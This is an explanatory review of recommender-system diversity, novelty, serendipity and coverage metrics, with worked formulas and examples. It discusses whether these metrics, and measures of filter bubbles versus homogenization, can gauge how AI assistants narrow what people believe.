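# Recommender-system diversity metrics as measures of how AI assistants affect what people believe

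## Why would metrics for recommender systems be used on AI assistants?

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as films, songs or news articles, from a catalogue for each user. Over more than twenty years, researchers have developed scores for whether these systems show people varied, unfamiliar or surprising items, and whether they keep people within a narrow part of the catalogue. Some researchers now apply closely related scores to AI assistants, the chatbots and writing tools that run on large language models (LLMs) and write their own answers. The worry is that assistants may narrow what people believe, or lead many people to believe the same things. The original scores were designed to evaluate lists of items, and it is an open question whether they can detect these effects on belief.

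### How a recommender works, and what accuracy means

A film service has a catalogue of everything it could show and a history of what each user has watched, rated or skipped. Its recommender uses a user's history to turn the catalogue into a ranked list, with the film that user will probably like best at the top.

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) describes two common methods of choosing what to recommend. Content-based software finds items similar to those in the user's history, so a reader of articles about cycling gets more cycling. Collaborative filtering finds users with similar tastes and suggests what they liked. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" is probably the best-known example. Many systems combine both methods.

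Accuracy is how well the recommendations match the user's interests. To test it, researchers hide some of the ratings that users have already given, let the system predict them, and measure how far off the predictions are. Companies can also count clicks. For a long time researchers competed mainly on accuracy, but by the early 2000s they were running out of room to improve it. Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues (2004) noticed in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* that new algorithms kept missing film ratings by an average of about 0.73 points on a five-point scale. They suspected a "magic barrier", because people rate the same film differently at different times, and no algorithm can predict a person's ratings more closely than that person repeats them.

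### Why researchers looked beyond accuracy

A worse problem than the barrier was that an accurate recommendation could be useless. Herlocker and colleagues give the example of a grocery shop whose software suggests bananas to every customer who has not yet picked some up. Statistically this is an excellent recommendation, since almost everyone buys bananas, but customers already know about bananas and have decided whether to buy them. The Beatles' *White Album* is a worse suggestion, because the fans who want it already own it and few people buy a second copy. The standard test favours such suggestions. It hides some of the things people have bought and checks whether the algorithm can find them, so an algorithm scores well by naming what people would have bought anyway.

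*Being accurate is not enough* (2006) argued that the narrow focus on accuracy had harmed the field. There was some evidence that users would accept less accuracy in exchange for more diversity. In *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues spread each list over more of the user's interests. Average accuracy fell, but users were more satisfied with the lists.

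Optimizing for accuracy can also make recommendations repetitive. If the software suggests items that resemble a user's history, and the user clicks on some of them, those clicks become the history for the next round. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop of "more of the same", in which the algorithm models behaviour that it has itself influenced. For *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed twelve daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and all twelve complained of repetition. One said, "It's like the algorithm only knows one side of me." The interviews illustrate how users experience the problem but cannot show how common the complaint is, because the sample was twelve young people recruited through mailing lists and social media.

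So researchers began to score recommender systems on qualities other than accuracy, using what they call beyond-accuracy metrics. The survey *Diversity, serendipity, novelty, and coverage* (Kaminskas and Bridge, 2016) is named after the four most discussed.

Diversity is how different the items in a list are from one another. Someone who searches for "orange" might want the colour, the fruit, the telephone company or the Dutch royal family, and a diverse page of results includes something about each. The most common measure of diversity, intra-list distance, is the average difference between all pairs of items in the list. Novelty is how unlikely it is that the user already knows an item. Researchers usually estimate it from the item's popularity, assuming that obscure items are new to most people. A serendipitous item is both surprising and useful, such as a film you love by a director you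 had never heard of. An unfamiliar film by your favourite director is novel but not serendipitous, because you would probably have come across it eventually. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system shows to at least one user, so it describes the whole system rather than one person's list.

Researchers disagree about these definitions. Herlocker and colleagues hold that a serendipitous item must also be novel. Vrijenhoek and colleagues disagree, because an article that a reader saw long ago can be serendipitous when recent events suddenly make it relevant again.

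### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and homogenization

Outside computer science, the fear of narrowing is better known as the "filter bubble", a term the activist and writer Eli Pariser introduced in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, Pariser argues that sites such as Google and Facebook use what a person seems to like to predict what that person will want next, and together create "a unique universe of information for each of us". He grants that people have always chosen media that suit them, but argues that personalization differs in three ways. Each person is alone in a filter bubble, whereas viewers of a golf channel share it with other golf fans. The bubble is also invisible, since Google does not tell people who it thinks they are. And people do not choose to enter it, as they would choose to turn on Fox News.

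An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear their own opinions back from one another, and it can form without an algorithm. Homogenization means that differences between people shrink, but the term is only useful if one specifies which differences. Recommender researchers usually mean differences in consumption. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, use it for users who consume similar content although their underlying tastes differ, such as when everyone watches the same blockbuster. This is nearly the opposite of Pariser's fear that people would drift apart.

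Researchers disagree about how well Pariser's filter-bubble thesis has fared. Xie and Qi write that it "has held up well empirically". Anwar and colleagues call the existence of filter bubbles far more contentious than that of homogenization, partly because Pariser never gave a definition that others could measure. Both papers cite a study of film recommendations by Nguyen and colleagues, but Xie and Qi take it as evidence that recommendations reduce variety over time, while Anwar and colleagues take it as evidence that they weaken the bubble. If careful readers can take the same study both ways, the word "bubble" is too loose to settle the question, which is a fair argument for having metrics.

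### The case for borrowing the metrics

AI assistants now choose information for many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users. When one of them asks for a good novel, or for the arguments against a new tax, the assistant mentions a few things and leaves out almost everything else it could have mentioned. It is selecting information, whatever software it runs on, and a slight lean towards the same few answers could reach more people than any newspaper does.

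The argument that accuracy is not enough also applies to AI assistants almost unchanged. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that a correct answer can still keep a person from other answers that are just as valid. They asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers and got only Euclid's classical proof, although mathematicians have at least 200. Requests to write about a famous physicist produced only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein, who is a correct and popular answer but not much help to someone hoping to discover a physicist. Their score is in effect coverage, with a list of valid answers in place of the catalogue.

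Recommender researchers have also been measuring diversity the longest, and have made mistakes doing it. Herlocker and colleagues warned against reporting coverage without accuracy, because a system can raise its coverage by making bogus predictions for every item. Assistants can also gain variety by giving bad answers. When Kirsten and colleagues kept asking models for another new name, they got more valid names than by repeating the plain question, but they also got invented people and people who didn't fit the question. For one model, Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid. Rewarding that model for variety alone would also reward it for inventing people.

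### The case for doubt

A film service recommends films from a catalogue of known size, but an assistant writes its answers, and there is no catalogue of things one might say about a tax. Researchers therefore have to decide what to count (names, claims, arguments or whole viewpoints) and what the full set would be. For physicists, they can use Wikipedia's list, with whatever gaps and biases it has. For a question such as "Why do people lie?" no list exists, so they must sort answers into kinds, and the same text will score as more varied if they use narrower kinds. Unlike a list of recommendations, a written answer can also mention five views and dismiss four of them, and a plain count of views would include all five.

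Users also have a larger role with an assistant, because they ask it questions and can ask again, whereas they mostly just receive a recommendation list. Kirsten and colleagues found that asking for several names at once, or following up with a request for alternatives, produced more valid names than asking the same plain question ten times. They conclude that narrowness is a property of the model and the interface together. A score based on single, plain questions may therefore understate the variety a persistent user gets, though it may be about right for other users.

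The more serious problem is that the metrics describe items, not what people believe. Herlocker and colleagues wrote in 2004 that a good measure of serendipity would look at how recommendations broaden a user's interests over time, and that they knew of no systematic attempt to make one. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found a similar gap in news, between technical scores such as intra-list distance and what people who study democracy want from diversity, which has to do with tolerance, inclusion and informed citizens. Researchers can make up for the missing catalogue, with some drawbacks, by agreeing on what to count, but whatever they count, the metric will still measure text rather than belief. What people believe also depends on the opinions they already hold and on whether they skim, forget, argue back or talk to their friends, and none of that appears in the text that the metric scores.

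### Four levels at which narrowing could happen

Discussions of AI and diversity tend to conflate four things: what the system says, what a person is exposed to, what the person writes or asks, and what the person believes. Suppose a primary school is thinking of abolishing homework, and many of its parents ask an AI assistant whether this is a good idea.

One could collect the text of all the system's answers and count the different arguments in it. The diversity metrics borrowed from recommender systems are best suited to this task. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reports a study of this kind, covering 27 models, 155 topics and about 70 million separate claims. It found that the variety of claims in the models' output had risen substantially over three years, which is encouraging, although the finding is only about text.

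Each parent sees one answer, or the first half of one, so a hundred varied answers to a hundred parents may still leave each of them with a single argument. But parents also hear from the class teacher, a grandmother and people at the school gate, so a narrow answer may do little harm. Recommender research has a similar gap between what a system suggests and what people consume. Anwar and colleagues study the items people consume because what users do with the suggestions changes the result.

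Then the parents write to the school or ask the assistant another question. Their letters are indirect evidence of what they believe. If the assistant drafted them, the head teacher may get forty similar letters from parents who do not agree about homework at all. Parents who have all come to hold the same view can also express it in forty different ways.

To find out what the parents believe, someone has to ask them whether homework should be abolished, how sure they are, and what their reasons are, preferably both before and after they consult the assistant. The assistant's answers and the letters can't substitute for asking them.

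At each of these levels, "narrowing" can mean that one person considers fewer things or that people become more alike. A parent who used to weigh children's sleep, reading and free time might now think only about sleep, or parents who used to disagree might now hold the same view for the same reasons. Either kind of narrowing can happen without the other, and one can even increase while the other decreases. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) shows how this can happen in shopping, using a mathematical model and simulated customers. Recommenders that rely on past sales cannot suggest a product that has hardly sold yet, even if a particular customer would like it very much. They can still lead each customer to products they haven't bought before, but these are often the same products for everyone. Each person's purchases then become more varied while total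 sales concentrate on fewer products.

An assistant could do the same to the parents more simply, by giving them all the same four arguments. A parent who had thought of only one would come away with a broader view of homework. But the parents as a group might well end up with fewer arguments than they started with, if the ones that only one family had thought of dropped out of the discussion.

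## How are diversity, novelty, serendipity and coverage calculated?

All four qualities have formulas, but researchers disagree about the formulas as well as the definitions. Han and Yamana (2017) reviewed 72 papers in *A Survey on Recommendation Methods Beyond Accuracy* and found that one group of papers used "coverage" to mean diversity. Interpreting a published score requires knowing its formula and the data that went into it.

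### Diversity within a list

The formula for the intra-list distance (ILD) of a list of n items is

ILD = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j, usually on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and Σ adds up the distances for every pair. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the fraction in front turns the sum into an average. If the pairs in a list of three films have distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the ILD is 0.6.

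The formula doesn't specify how to measure distance. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024) distinguish metrics based on metadata (labels such as genre) from those based on the content itself. The simplest choice is to give two items a distance of 0 if they belong to the same category and 1 if they don't. ILD is then the share of pairs whose items belong to different categories.

In *Informfully Recommenders*, Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit for testing news recommenders. In one test, they aimed for lists of 20 articles, with four clearly negative in tone, six mildly negative, six mildly positive and four clearly positive. Such a list has 190 pairs of articles, and 148 of them differ in tone, so its ILD is 148/190, or 0.78. An even split, with five articles of each tone, scores 0.79, the highest possible. For a German dataset, they sorted articles into only two tones, which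 lowers the highest possible score to 0.53. An ILD of 0.5 would therefore be nearly perfect with two categories but mediocre with four, so scores based on different sets of categories can't be compared.

Many items belong to several categories. In *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems* (2011), Vargas and Castells calculated the Jaccard distance between two films by dividing the number of genres the films share by the number of genres that either film has, then subtracting the result from 1. An action comedy and an action thriller share one genre out of three, so their distance is two-thirds. The same calculation works on texts treated as sets of words, but then "doctor" and "physician" are as different as "doctor" and "banana".

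Embeddings partly solve this problem. An embedding is a long list of numbers that software computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 when the arrows point the same way. Embeddings can handle synonyms, but the distances between them are harder to interpret than distances based on genres.

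Distance can also be calculated from users' behaviour. Vargas and Castells did this for music, where they had no genre labels, by treating two artists as similar if the same people listened to both. This method needs no description of the artists, but it leaves unclear in what sense a "diverse" playlist is diverse. In studies with more than 500 people, Jesse et al. (2022) found that diversity scores of this kind can match how varied a list looks to users, but that the match depends on how one computes similarity.

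Calculating ILD requires a list and a way to compare its items, but not a catalogue, a user history or any sign that the user wants the items. Because ILD is an average over pairs, a list with duplicates can score higher than one without them.

### Novelty

The usual formula for an item's novelty is

novelty(i) = −log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of users who have already watched, bought or rated item i. The unit is the bit. A film that half the users have seen scores 1 bit, a film that a quarter have seen scores 2, and a film that one user in 64 has seen scores 6, because each halving of the audience adds one bit. The novelty of a list is the average over its items, so two films at 1 bit and one at 6 bits give a list a novelty of about 2.7 bits.

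In information theory, this quantity is called surprisal. The logarithm gives a lot of weight to very obscure items, so a drop from 2% of users to 1% adds as much novelty as a drop from 50% to 25%. Some researchers use the simpler 1 − p(i). Vargas and Castells tried both and found that the two forms gave the same comparison between recommenders, apart from the scale.

This formula requires records of what many users did, but it does not use the history of the person who gets the recommendation. A film therefore gets the same novelty score for everyone, including people who have seen it. The records also leave out what people do outside the streaming service, such as watching a film at a friend's house.

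Han and Yamana identify two reasons why a user may not know an item: it may be unpopular, or the user may have no interest in that kind of item. A person who ignores sport, for example, may never have heard of a famous footballer. Popularity only captures the first reason. To capture the second, Vargas and Castells calculate the average distance between the recommended items and the items in the user's history. They point out that novelty is a matter of degree, and give the example of discovering *Rocky V*, which is presumably less novel to someone who has seen the first four films.

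The two versions can rank systems differently. In tests on a million film ratings from 6,040 users, a content-based recommender scored higher than collaborative filtering on popularity-based novelty but lower on distance from the user's history. It recommended obscure films that were very similar to what people had already watched. The distance score is probably more relevant to whether a system keeps people within a narrow range, although the popularity score is easier to calculate.

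Neither version accounts for whether the user likes the items or sees them. Vargas and Castells account for both by multiplying each item's novelty by the estimated probability that the user finds it relevant and by a weight that decreases down the list. In one of their tests, each position had 85% of the weight of the one above it, so the tenth had less than a quarter of the weight of the first.

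Two lists of ten items for the same user illustrate the effect. The user likes the first seven items on each list and dislikes the last three. The first list starts with well-known items and has its obscure items in the lower half. The second starts with three obscure items that the user likes. On the plain version of the metric, the first list scores higher (0.69 to 0.60), but only because it contains one extra obscure item, which the user dislikes. With both weights, the second list scores higher (0.55 to 0.34). The weights matter even more for random recommendations. In the tests on real data, randomly drawn lists had the highest plain novelty and diversity scores, or came close to it, but their scores fell sharply when relevance was included.

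### Serendipity

A serendipitous item has to be unexpected and useful, so the metric has two steps. Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*, judge what is unexpected by comparing the recommender with a deliberately primitive one that works from the same data. If R is the set of items the recommender suggests and P is the set the primitive one suggests, the unexpected items are those in R that are not in P. Then

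serendipity = Σ u(i) / N

where N is the number of unexpected items, u(i) is 1 if the user finds unexpected item i useful and 0 if not, and the sum runs over the unexpected items only. Suppose a system recommends ten films, and six of them are also on the primitive system's list. If the user likes three of the other four, serendipity is 3/4, or 0.75.

Dividing by N gives a perfect score of 1 to a system that recommends nine obvious films and one pleasant surprise, a higher score than the system with three pleasant surprises gets. Dividing by the length of the whole list instead measures how often users come across something both surprising and good, and gives 0.1 for the first system and 0.3 for the second.

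The choice of primitive system also affects the result. A little-known action film recommended to a fan of action films is unexpected if the primitive system lists the most popular films, but it may not be if the system lists films in the user's favourite genre. Ge and colleagues give a clearer example of serendipity, in which a fan of action films watches a documentary and turns out to enjoy it.

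Usefulness is harder to measure because the user must ultimately judge it. Ge and colleagues proposed, but had not yet run, an experiment in which people would hear up to 30 seconds of each recommended song without its title or artist, then say whether they already knew it and whether they liked it.

*Combating the Filter Bubble* (2019) uses students' ratings to compare five algorithms that recommend university courses. The three algorithms designed for diversity did better on unexpectedness, novelty and overall serendipity, but the other two did better on "successfulness". A single serendipity score that combines unexpectedness and successfulness can therefore hide a gain in one and a loss in the other.

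*Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) measures the unexpected part of serendipity differently. It uses Bayesian surprise, which is the amount by which a new observation changes the probabilities in a statistical model. The paper calculates this for the topics of books and checks the scores against reviews that people had labelled for surprise. Of all the formulas in this section, this one is the closest to a measure of changed belief. But the probabilities belong to a model of the reader, so they can change even if the reader's own beliefs do not.

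Serendipity gets much less attention than the other qualities, perhaps because it is hard to measure. Only eight of the 72 papers in Han and Yamana's survey examined it.

### Coverage and aggregate diversity

The metrics so far score one list at a time. Catalogue coverage describes the system as a whole:

coverage = |L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₘ| / |I|

L₁ to Lₘ are all the lists the system produced during the observation period, and I is the catalogue. The symbol ∪ merges the lists so that each item appears once, and the vertical bars mean "the number of items in".

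Suppose a catalogue has ten films: three comedies, three thrillers, three documentaries and a musical. Three users each get a list of three films. If they all get the same comedy, thriller and documentary, the system has shown three of the ten films, so coverage is 0.3. If each user gets a different comedy, thriller and documentary, the system has shown nine, so coverage is 0.9. If distance is measured by genre, every user's ILD is 1 in both cases, and no user could tell from their own list which system they were using.

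Catalogue coverage depends on how many recommendation lists one collects. Three lists of three films cover at most nine films, while a million lists might cover the whole catalogue. Ge and colleagues therefore suggest finding the point at which more lists barely raise coverage. They also propose a weighted version that counts only items that would be useful to the person, so a shop's score does not fall because it fails to recommend DVDs to someone looking for CDs. Prediction coverage is the share of items that the system is able to recommend, whether or not it ever does. Some collaborative filtering systems, for example, cannot recommend a film until enough people have rated it.

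Coverage counts an item shown once the same as an item shown a million times, which is its main weakness. Entropy and the Gini coefficient measure how evenly the recommendations are spread over the items. Researchers call this aggregate diversity or, in shops, sales diversity. *Subprofile-Aware Diversification* notes that some papers call it just "diversity", which makes it easy to confuse with ILD.

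entropy = −Σ q(i) log₂ q(i)

Here q(i) is the share of all recommendations that went to item i, whereas p(i) in the novelty formula was the share of users who knew the item. Entropy is 0 if every recommendation is for the same item, and it is highest when all items get equal shares. Three equally common films have an entropy of 1.58 bits, and nine have 3.17 bits. Hill–Shannon diversity converts entropy into an equivalent number of equally common items, which is easier to interpret.

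Gini coefficient = Σ (2k − n − 1) q(k) / (n − 1)

In this formula, k is an item's place when the n items in the catalogue are sorted from least to most recommended. The most recommended items get positive weights and the least recommended get negative ones. The result is 0 if all items have equal shares and 1 if a single item gets everything. Economists use the Gini coefficient in much the same way to measure income inequality.

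The table gives all the scores for the two cases above and for a third, in which each user gets films from only one genre.

| What the three users get | ILD of each list | Coverage | Entropy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same comedy, thriller and documentary | 1 | 0.3 | 1.58 bits | 0.78 |
| A different comedy, thriller and documentary each | 1 | 0.9 | 3.17 bits | 0.11 |
| Three comedies for one, three thrillers for another, three documentaries for the third | 0 | 0.9 | 3.17 bits | 0.11 |

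The scores for the whole system are identical in the last two rows, although the users' experiences are very different. This is because coverage, entropy and the Gini coefficient pool everyone's recommendations, which discards the information about who received what. ILD is the same in the first two rows, so it can't distinguish them. Telling all three cases apart requires at least one score for the whole system and one for individual users' lists, such as ILD.

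Entropy and the Gini coefficient show when recommendations are spread unevenly across items, which coverage does not. Suppose a service makes 1,000 recommendations from the same ten films, with 991 for one film and one for each of the other nine. Coverage is 1, the maximum, but entropy is only 0.1 bits out of a possible 3.3, and the Gini coefficient is 0.99.

The scores also differ in how much they depend on the catalogue. If the service in the second row of the table added 90 films and never showed them to anybody, coverage would fall from 0.9 to 0.09 and the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.11 to 0.92. Entropy would not change, because items with a share of zero add nothing to the sum. This makes entropy the easiest of the three to apply to an AI assistant, which has no catalogue.

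The name "Gini" can refer to two different measures. *Beyond-accuracy* (Duricic, Kowald and colleagues, 2023), a review of recommenders based on neural networks, gives the formula 1 − Σ q(i)² for the Gini coefficient. This formula is for the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two recommendations drawn at random are for different items. The index goes up as recommendations become more even, whereas the Gini coefficient goes down. Between the first and second rows of the table, the index rises from 0.67 to 0.89 while the coefficient falls from 0.78 to 0.11. A reader who compares "Gini" values from different papers could easily mistake the more varied system for the narrower one.

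### How the metrics relate to one another

The choice of score would matter little if the scores always rose and fell together. Most studies look at a single quality, so Kaminskas and Bridge ran experiments for their survey to compare several. They asked, for example, whether increasing serendipity also increases novelty (Bridge, *Research Projects*). They started with recommenders tuned to find as many as possible of the items a user likes. They then re-ordered the lists to raise diversity, novelty or serendipity, and measured the effect on the other qualities.

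Kaminskas and Bridge found that novelty had a positive influence on coverage, which makes sense because a system that favours obscure items spreads its recommendations over more of the catalogue. Diversity was also positively associated with novelty, but they report this for diversity based on ratings, where two items are far apart if different people like them.

That detail may explain a puzzling result from Vargas and Castells, who re-ordered lists in two datasets to favour less popular items. For films, novelty (on the 1 − p scale) rose from 0.91 to 0.99 but ILD fell from 0.72 to 0.66. For music, novelty rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and ILD also rose, from 0.89 to 0.95. They measured the distance between films by genre and the distance between artists by who listened to them. Two obscure artists rarely share many listeners, so they tend to look far apart even if they play the same kind of music.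 This is only a plausible explanation, because the datasets differ in other ways. If it is right, part of the link between diversity and novelty comes from the choice of distance measure and has little to do with variety as a listener would understand it.

Ge and colleagues argue that increasing serendipity also increases coverage, but that the reverse need not hold, since a system can recommend many items that people find useless. They also expect coverage to fall as accuracy rises, because the most accurate predictions are for popular items with many ratings. They base these claims on how recommenders work, not on an experiment.

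However, increasing diversity does not always reduce accuracy. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) tests a recommender that tries to pick items likely to make a user curious. On three datasets, it improved accuracy, diversity and novelty together, and did better on diversity than two methods designed to increase it. Bridge also reports that a method developed with Mesut Kaya, which tries to cover each of a user's separate interests, often avoided the usual trade-off between relevance and diversity.

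### Which metrics current toolkits include

Researchers often calculate these scores with free software packages. Heitz and colleagues compared their package with eleven others and found that six of the others include metrics beyond accuracy: Cornac, daisyRec 2.0, Elliot, Microsoft Recommenders, RecBole and RecPack. Their package extends Cornac and adds ten diversity metrics. Five are traditional: ILD, a version of ILD that accounts for rank and relevance, the Gini coefficient, α-nDCG and binomial diversity. The other five compare recommendations with a target or reference mix, such as a reader's history or the pool of available articles.

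Software for these metrics is available, but a review of research on recommender evaluation found that studies rarely assess qualities beyond accuracy (Bauer et al., 2024). Most rely on a few accuracy scores and a few datasets. The packages also make some metrics much easier to obtain than others. Only one of the eleven, Cornac with an add-on, supports experiments with live users. With the other ten, a researcher can calculate ILD or coverage from stored data in minutes but has no built-in way to ask users whether a recommendation was surprising or useful.

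## How does measuring a filter bubble differ from measuring homogenization?

An assistant that gave everybody the same answers would break up filter bubbles, but it would also homogenize what its users see. A study that measured only bubbles would report an improvement.

### Variety between users and within users

Anwar and colleagues separate the two effects by giving every item a position on a line. In their paper the position represents genre, but it could equally represent a view, from strongly against a policy to strongly in favour. For each user, they calculate the average position of the items consumed and the variance, which is the average squared distance of the items from that average. A user with a small variance consumes items that are close together. Then

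inter-user diversity = the variance of the users' averages

intra-user diversity = the average of the users' variances

filter-bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

The effect is strong when users are far apart (news researchers call something similar "fragmentation") or when each user's material is narrow. For homogenization, the paper uses

homogeneity = 1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)

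This score falls as either kind of diversity rises. Anwar and colleagues grant that a more natural measure would be 1 divided by the standard deviation of everything all users consumed, but that measure does not show the two kinds of diversity separately. Across the seven algorithms they tested, their score and the natural measure had a correlation of 0.93. In an appendix they try the simpler 1 / (inter + intra), which has a correlation of 0.9999 with the natural measure. Such a high correlation is almost guaranteed, because the two kinds of diversity add up to the total variance when all users consume the same number of items, so both measures are calculated from that variance.

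### Four users and an assistant

Suppose four people each read two articles about a contested tax. Negative positions oppose the tax and positive ones support it. The four people's average positions are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and each person's articles are one point to either side of their average, so each person's variance is 1. The variance of the averages is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4, or 2.5. The filter-bubble effect is 2.5/1 = 2.5, and the total variance is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5.

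All four then switch to an assistant that gives everyone the same balanced pair of articles, at −1 and 1. Everyone's average is now 0, so inter-user diversity and the filter-bubble effect are both 0. Each person's variance is still 1, so nobody sees a wider range than before, and the total variance has fallen from 3.5 to 1. The assistant gets the best possible filter-bubble score, although all four people now receive identical information, whatever they go on to believe.

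Other assistants would change the scores in other ways:

| What the four people read | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Filter-bubble effect | Total variance | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their original articles | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.37 |
| The same balanced pair for everyone (−1 and 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same wide pair for everyone (−2 and 2) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
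| A narrower pair around each person's own average (0.5 to either side) | 2.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.75 | 0.40 |
| A wider pair around each person's own average (2 to either side) | 2.5 | 4 | 0.63 | 6.5 | 0.21 |

Filter-bubble and homogeneity scores can move in the same direction. Both rise when the assistant narrows each person's reading around their existing average, and both fall when it widens that reading.

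The table also shows a weakness in the homogeneity score. When all four people read the same wide pair of articles, homogeneity is 0.25, lower than the 0.37 for their original, mostly different articles. The formula treats the two kinds of diversity alike, so swapping their values would leave the score unchanged. The score measures how spread out the material is overall, not whether people share it. The inter-user and intra-user figures are more informative than either score that combines them.

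### What earlier studies measured

The best-known evidence from real users comes from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the research lab GroupLens. For *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen and colleagues followed users' ratings over time (described in GroupLens, 2014). They discarded each person's first 15 ratings and those from the following three months, partly to exclude films that people had watched before joining, and divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. They used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films were in content. Both users' choices and the site's recommendations became narrower over time. But choices narrowed less among people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks than among people who had never taken any.

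This explains how Xie and Qi could cite the study as evidence of narrowing while Anwar and colleagues cited it as evidence against bubbles. The finding about recommendations is weaker than the finding about narrowing, because users chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may already have been more open to unfamiliar films. The comparison also concerns only how varied each user's films were, so it cannot show whether the people who followed recommendations ended up watching the same films as one another.

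In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) suggest that people narrow their choices even without a recommender because trying one item teaches them about similar ones. In their example, a user with no particular expectations of four items tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. The user now expects 0.25 from the two most similar items and 0.125 from the least similar one, and so picks a similar item next. If the first item is instead worth −0.5, the user expects −0.25 from the two most similar items and −0.125 from the least similar one, which now looks best. But a sufficiently cautious user still picks a similar item, because its value is less uncertain.

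Aridor and colleagues then simulated users who each chose 20 items out of 200. Some users got recommendations based on how much people in general valued each item. Each of these users chose a wider range of items than users without recommendations did, but their choices also overlapped more. The researchers measured this overlap with the Jaccard index (1 minus the Jaccard distance), so a higher value means that users are more alike. They concluded that recommenders create a tradeoff between variety within each user's choices and variety between users.

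The simulation also gives a reason not to treat variety within a user's choices as good in itself. Among users who got no recommendations and did not mind risk, those with the most varied choices tended to enjoy them less, because a bad experience sent them to a distant part of the catalogue and a good one gave them a reason to stay where they were.

Fleder and Hosanagar quantified the shopping example, in which individuals' purchases become more varied while total sales concentrate. They simulated 50 customers and 50 products, first without recommendations and then with them. An ordinary collaborative filter raised the Gini coefficient of sales from 0.72 to 0.81 and reduced the average number of different products each person bought from 1.67 to 1.47, so variety fell at both levels. Individual variety rose while sales concentrated only when the filter gave less weight to popular products.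 Each person then bought 1.83 different products on average, and the Gini coefficient rose slightly, to 0.74. *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), a blog post about the paper, uses this result to answer people who object that Netflix has broadened their own taste in films. They may well be right about themselves, but their experience is little evidence of how varied everyone's viewing is taken together.

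The result also depends on what the recommender is compared with. When Fleder and Hosanagar gave the customers a list of the top five sellers instead, the Gini coefficient reached 0.85. Both recommenders therefore made sales more varied than a best-seller list would, but less varied than no advice. An assistant could likewise look narrow compared with a library but broad compared with the one newspaper a person used to read.

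But a Gini coefficient does not show how alike the customers are. If all customers buy only the same product, the coefficient is 1, and if they all buy every product equally, it is 0, yet their purchases are identical in both cases. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) instead compared pairs of users, again with the Jaccard index. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should enjoy some of the same things. The paper therefore also simulated an ideal recommender with exact information about what each user would enjoy, and checked whether other systems produced more overlap than this one.

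They ran this test on communities of 100 simulated users. When they trained the software only once, overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they kept retraining it on choices it had already influenced, every method except random recommendation produced more overlap than the ideal. This was true whether they paired each user with the most similar other user or with a random one. The extra overlap between random pairs means that the whole population was converging, whereas extra overlap only between similar users would have suggested that people were separating into groups. A plain popularity ranking, which gives everyone the same list, increased the overlap between random pairs the most, and content-based software increased it the least. The users whose enjoyment fell furthest below the ideal also tended to be the most homogenized.

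### Whether there has to be a trade-off

Anwar et al. argue that earlier work assumed the trade-off between bubbles and homogenization. They say Nguyen et al. and Aridor et al. treated a bubble as a narrow range within each user and homogenization as overlap between users. But overlap depends on both how widely each user reads and how much users differ from one another. If two people with different tastes both start to read more widely, they will probably come across more of the same articles, even if the average of what each person reads stays the same. Part of the trade-off may therefore come from the choice of measures.

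In their own simulation, 1,000 users each consumed one item per round for 100 rounds. How much a user enjoyed an item depended on its quality and on how close it was to the user's taste, and users had only a rough idea of either. Recommenders that relied on past consumption weakened the filter-bubble effect, but mainly by bringing users' averages closer together. Most users had tastes near the middle of the scale, so items near the middle became the most popular, and the recommenders then steered everyone towards them. Average intra-user diversity hardly changed, although people with unusual tastes got a wider range of items and people with mainstream tastes got a narrower one.

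This conflicts with Aridor and colleagues' simulation, in which recommendations widened each person's range. The two simulations make different assumptions about what users know and how they choose, so neither can establish what happens on a real platform.

A strong filter-bubble effect is not necessarily a sign of harm either. When Anwar and colleagues gave users perfect information about both quality and genre, the effect was stronger than with no recommendations, because people could find good items that suited them. The researchers do not recommend minimizing or maximizing the effect in general, but they show that designers could influence the two kinds of diversity separately. Promoting the most popular items within each genre brought users' averages closer together and widened each user's range. Promoting good items from unusual genres increased both kinds of diversity, which reduced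 homogeneity but strengthened the filter-bubble effect.

### Newer measures

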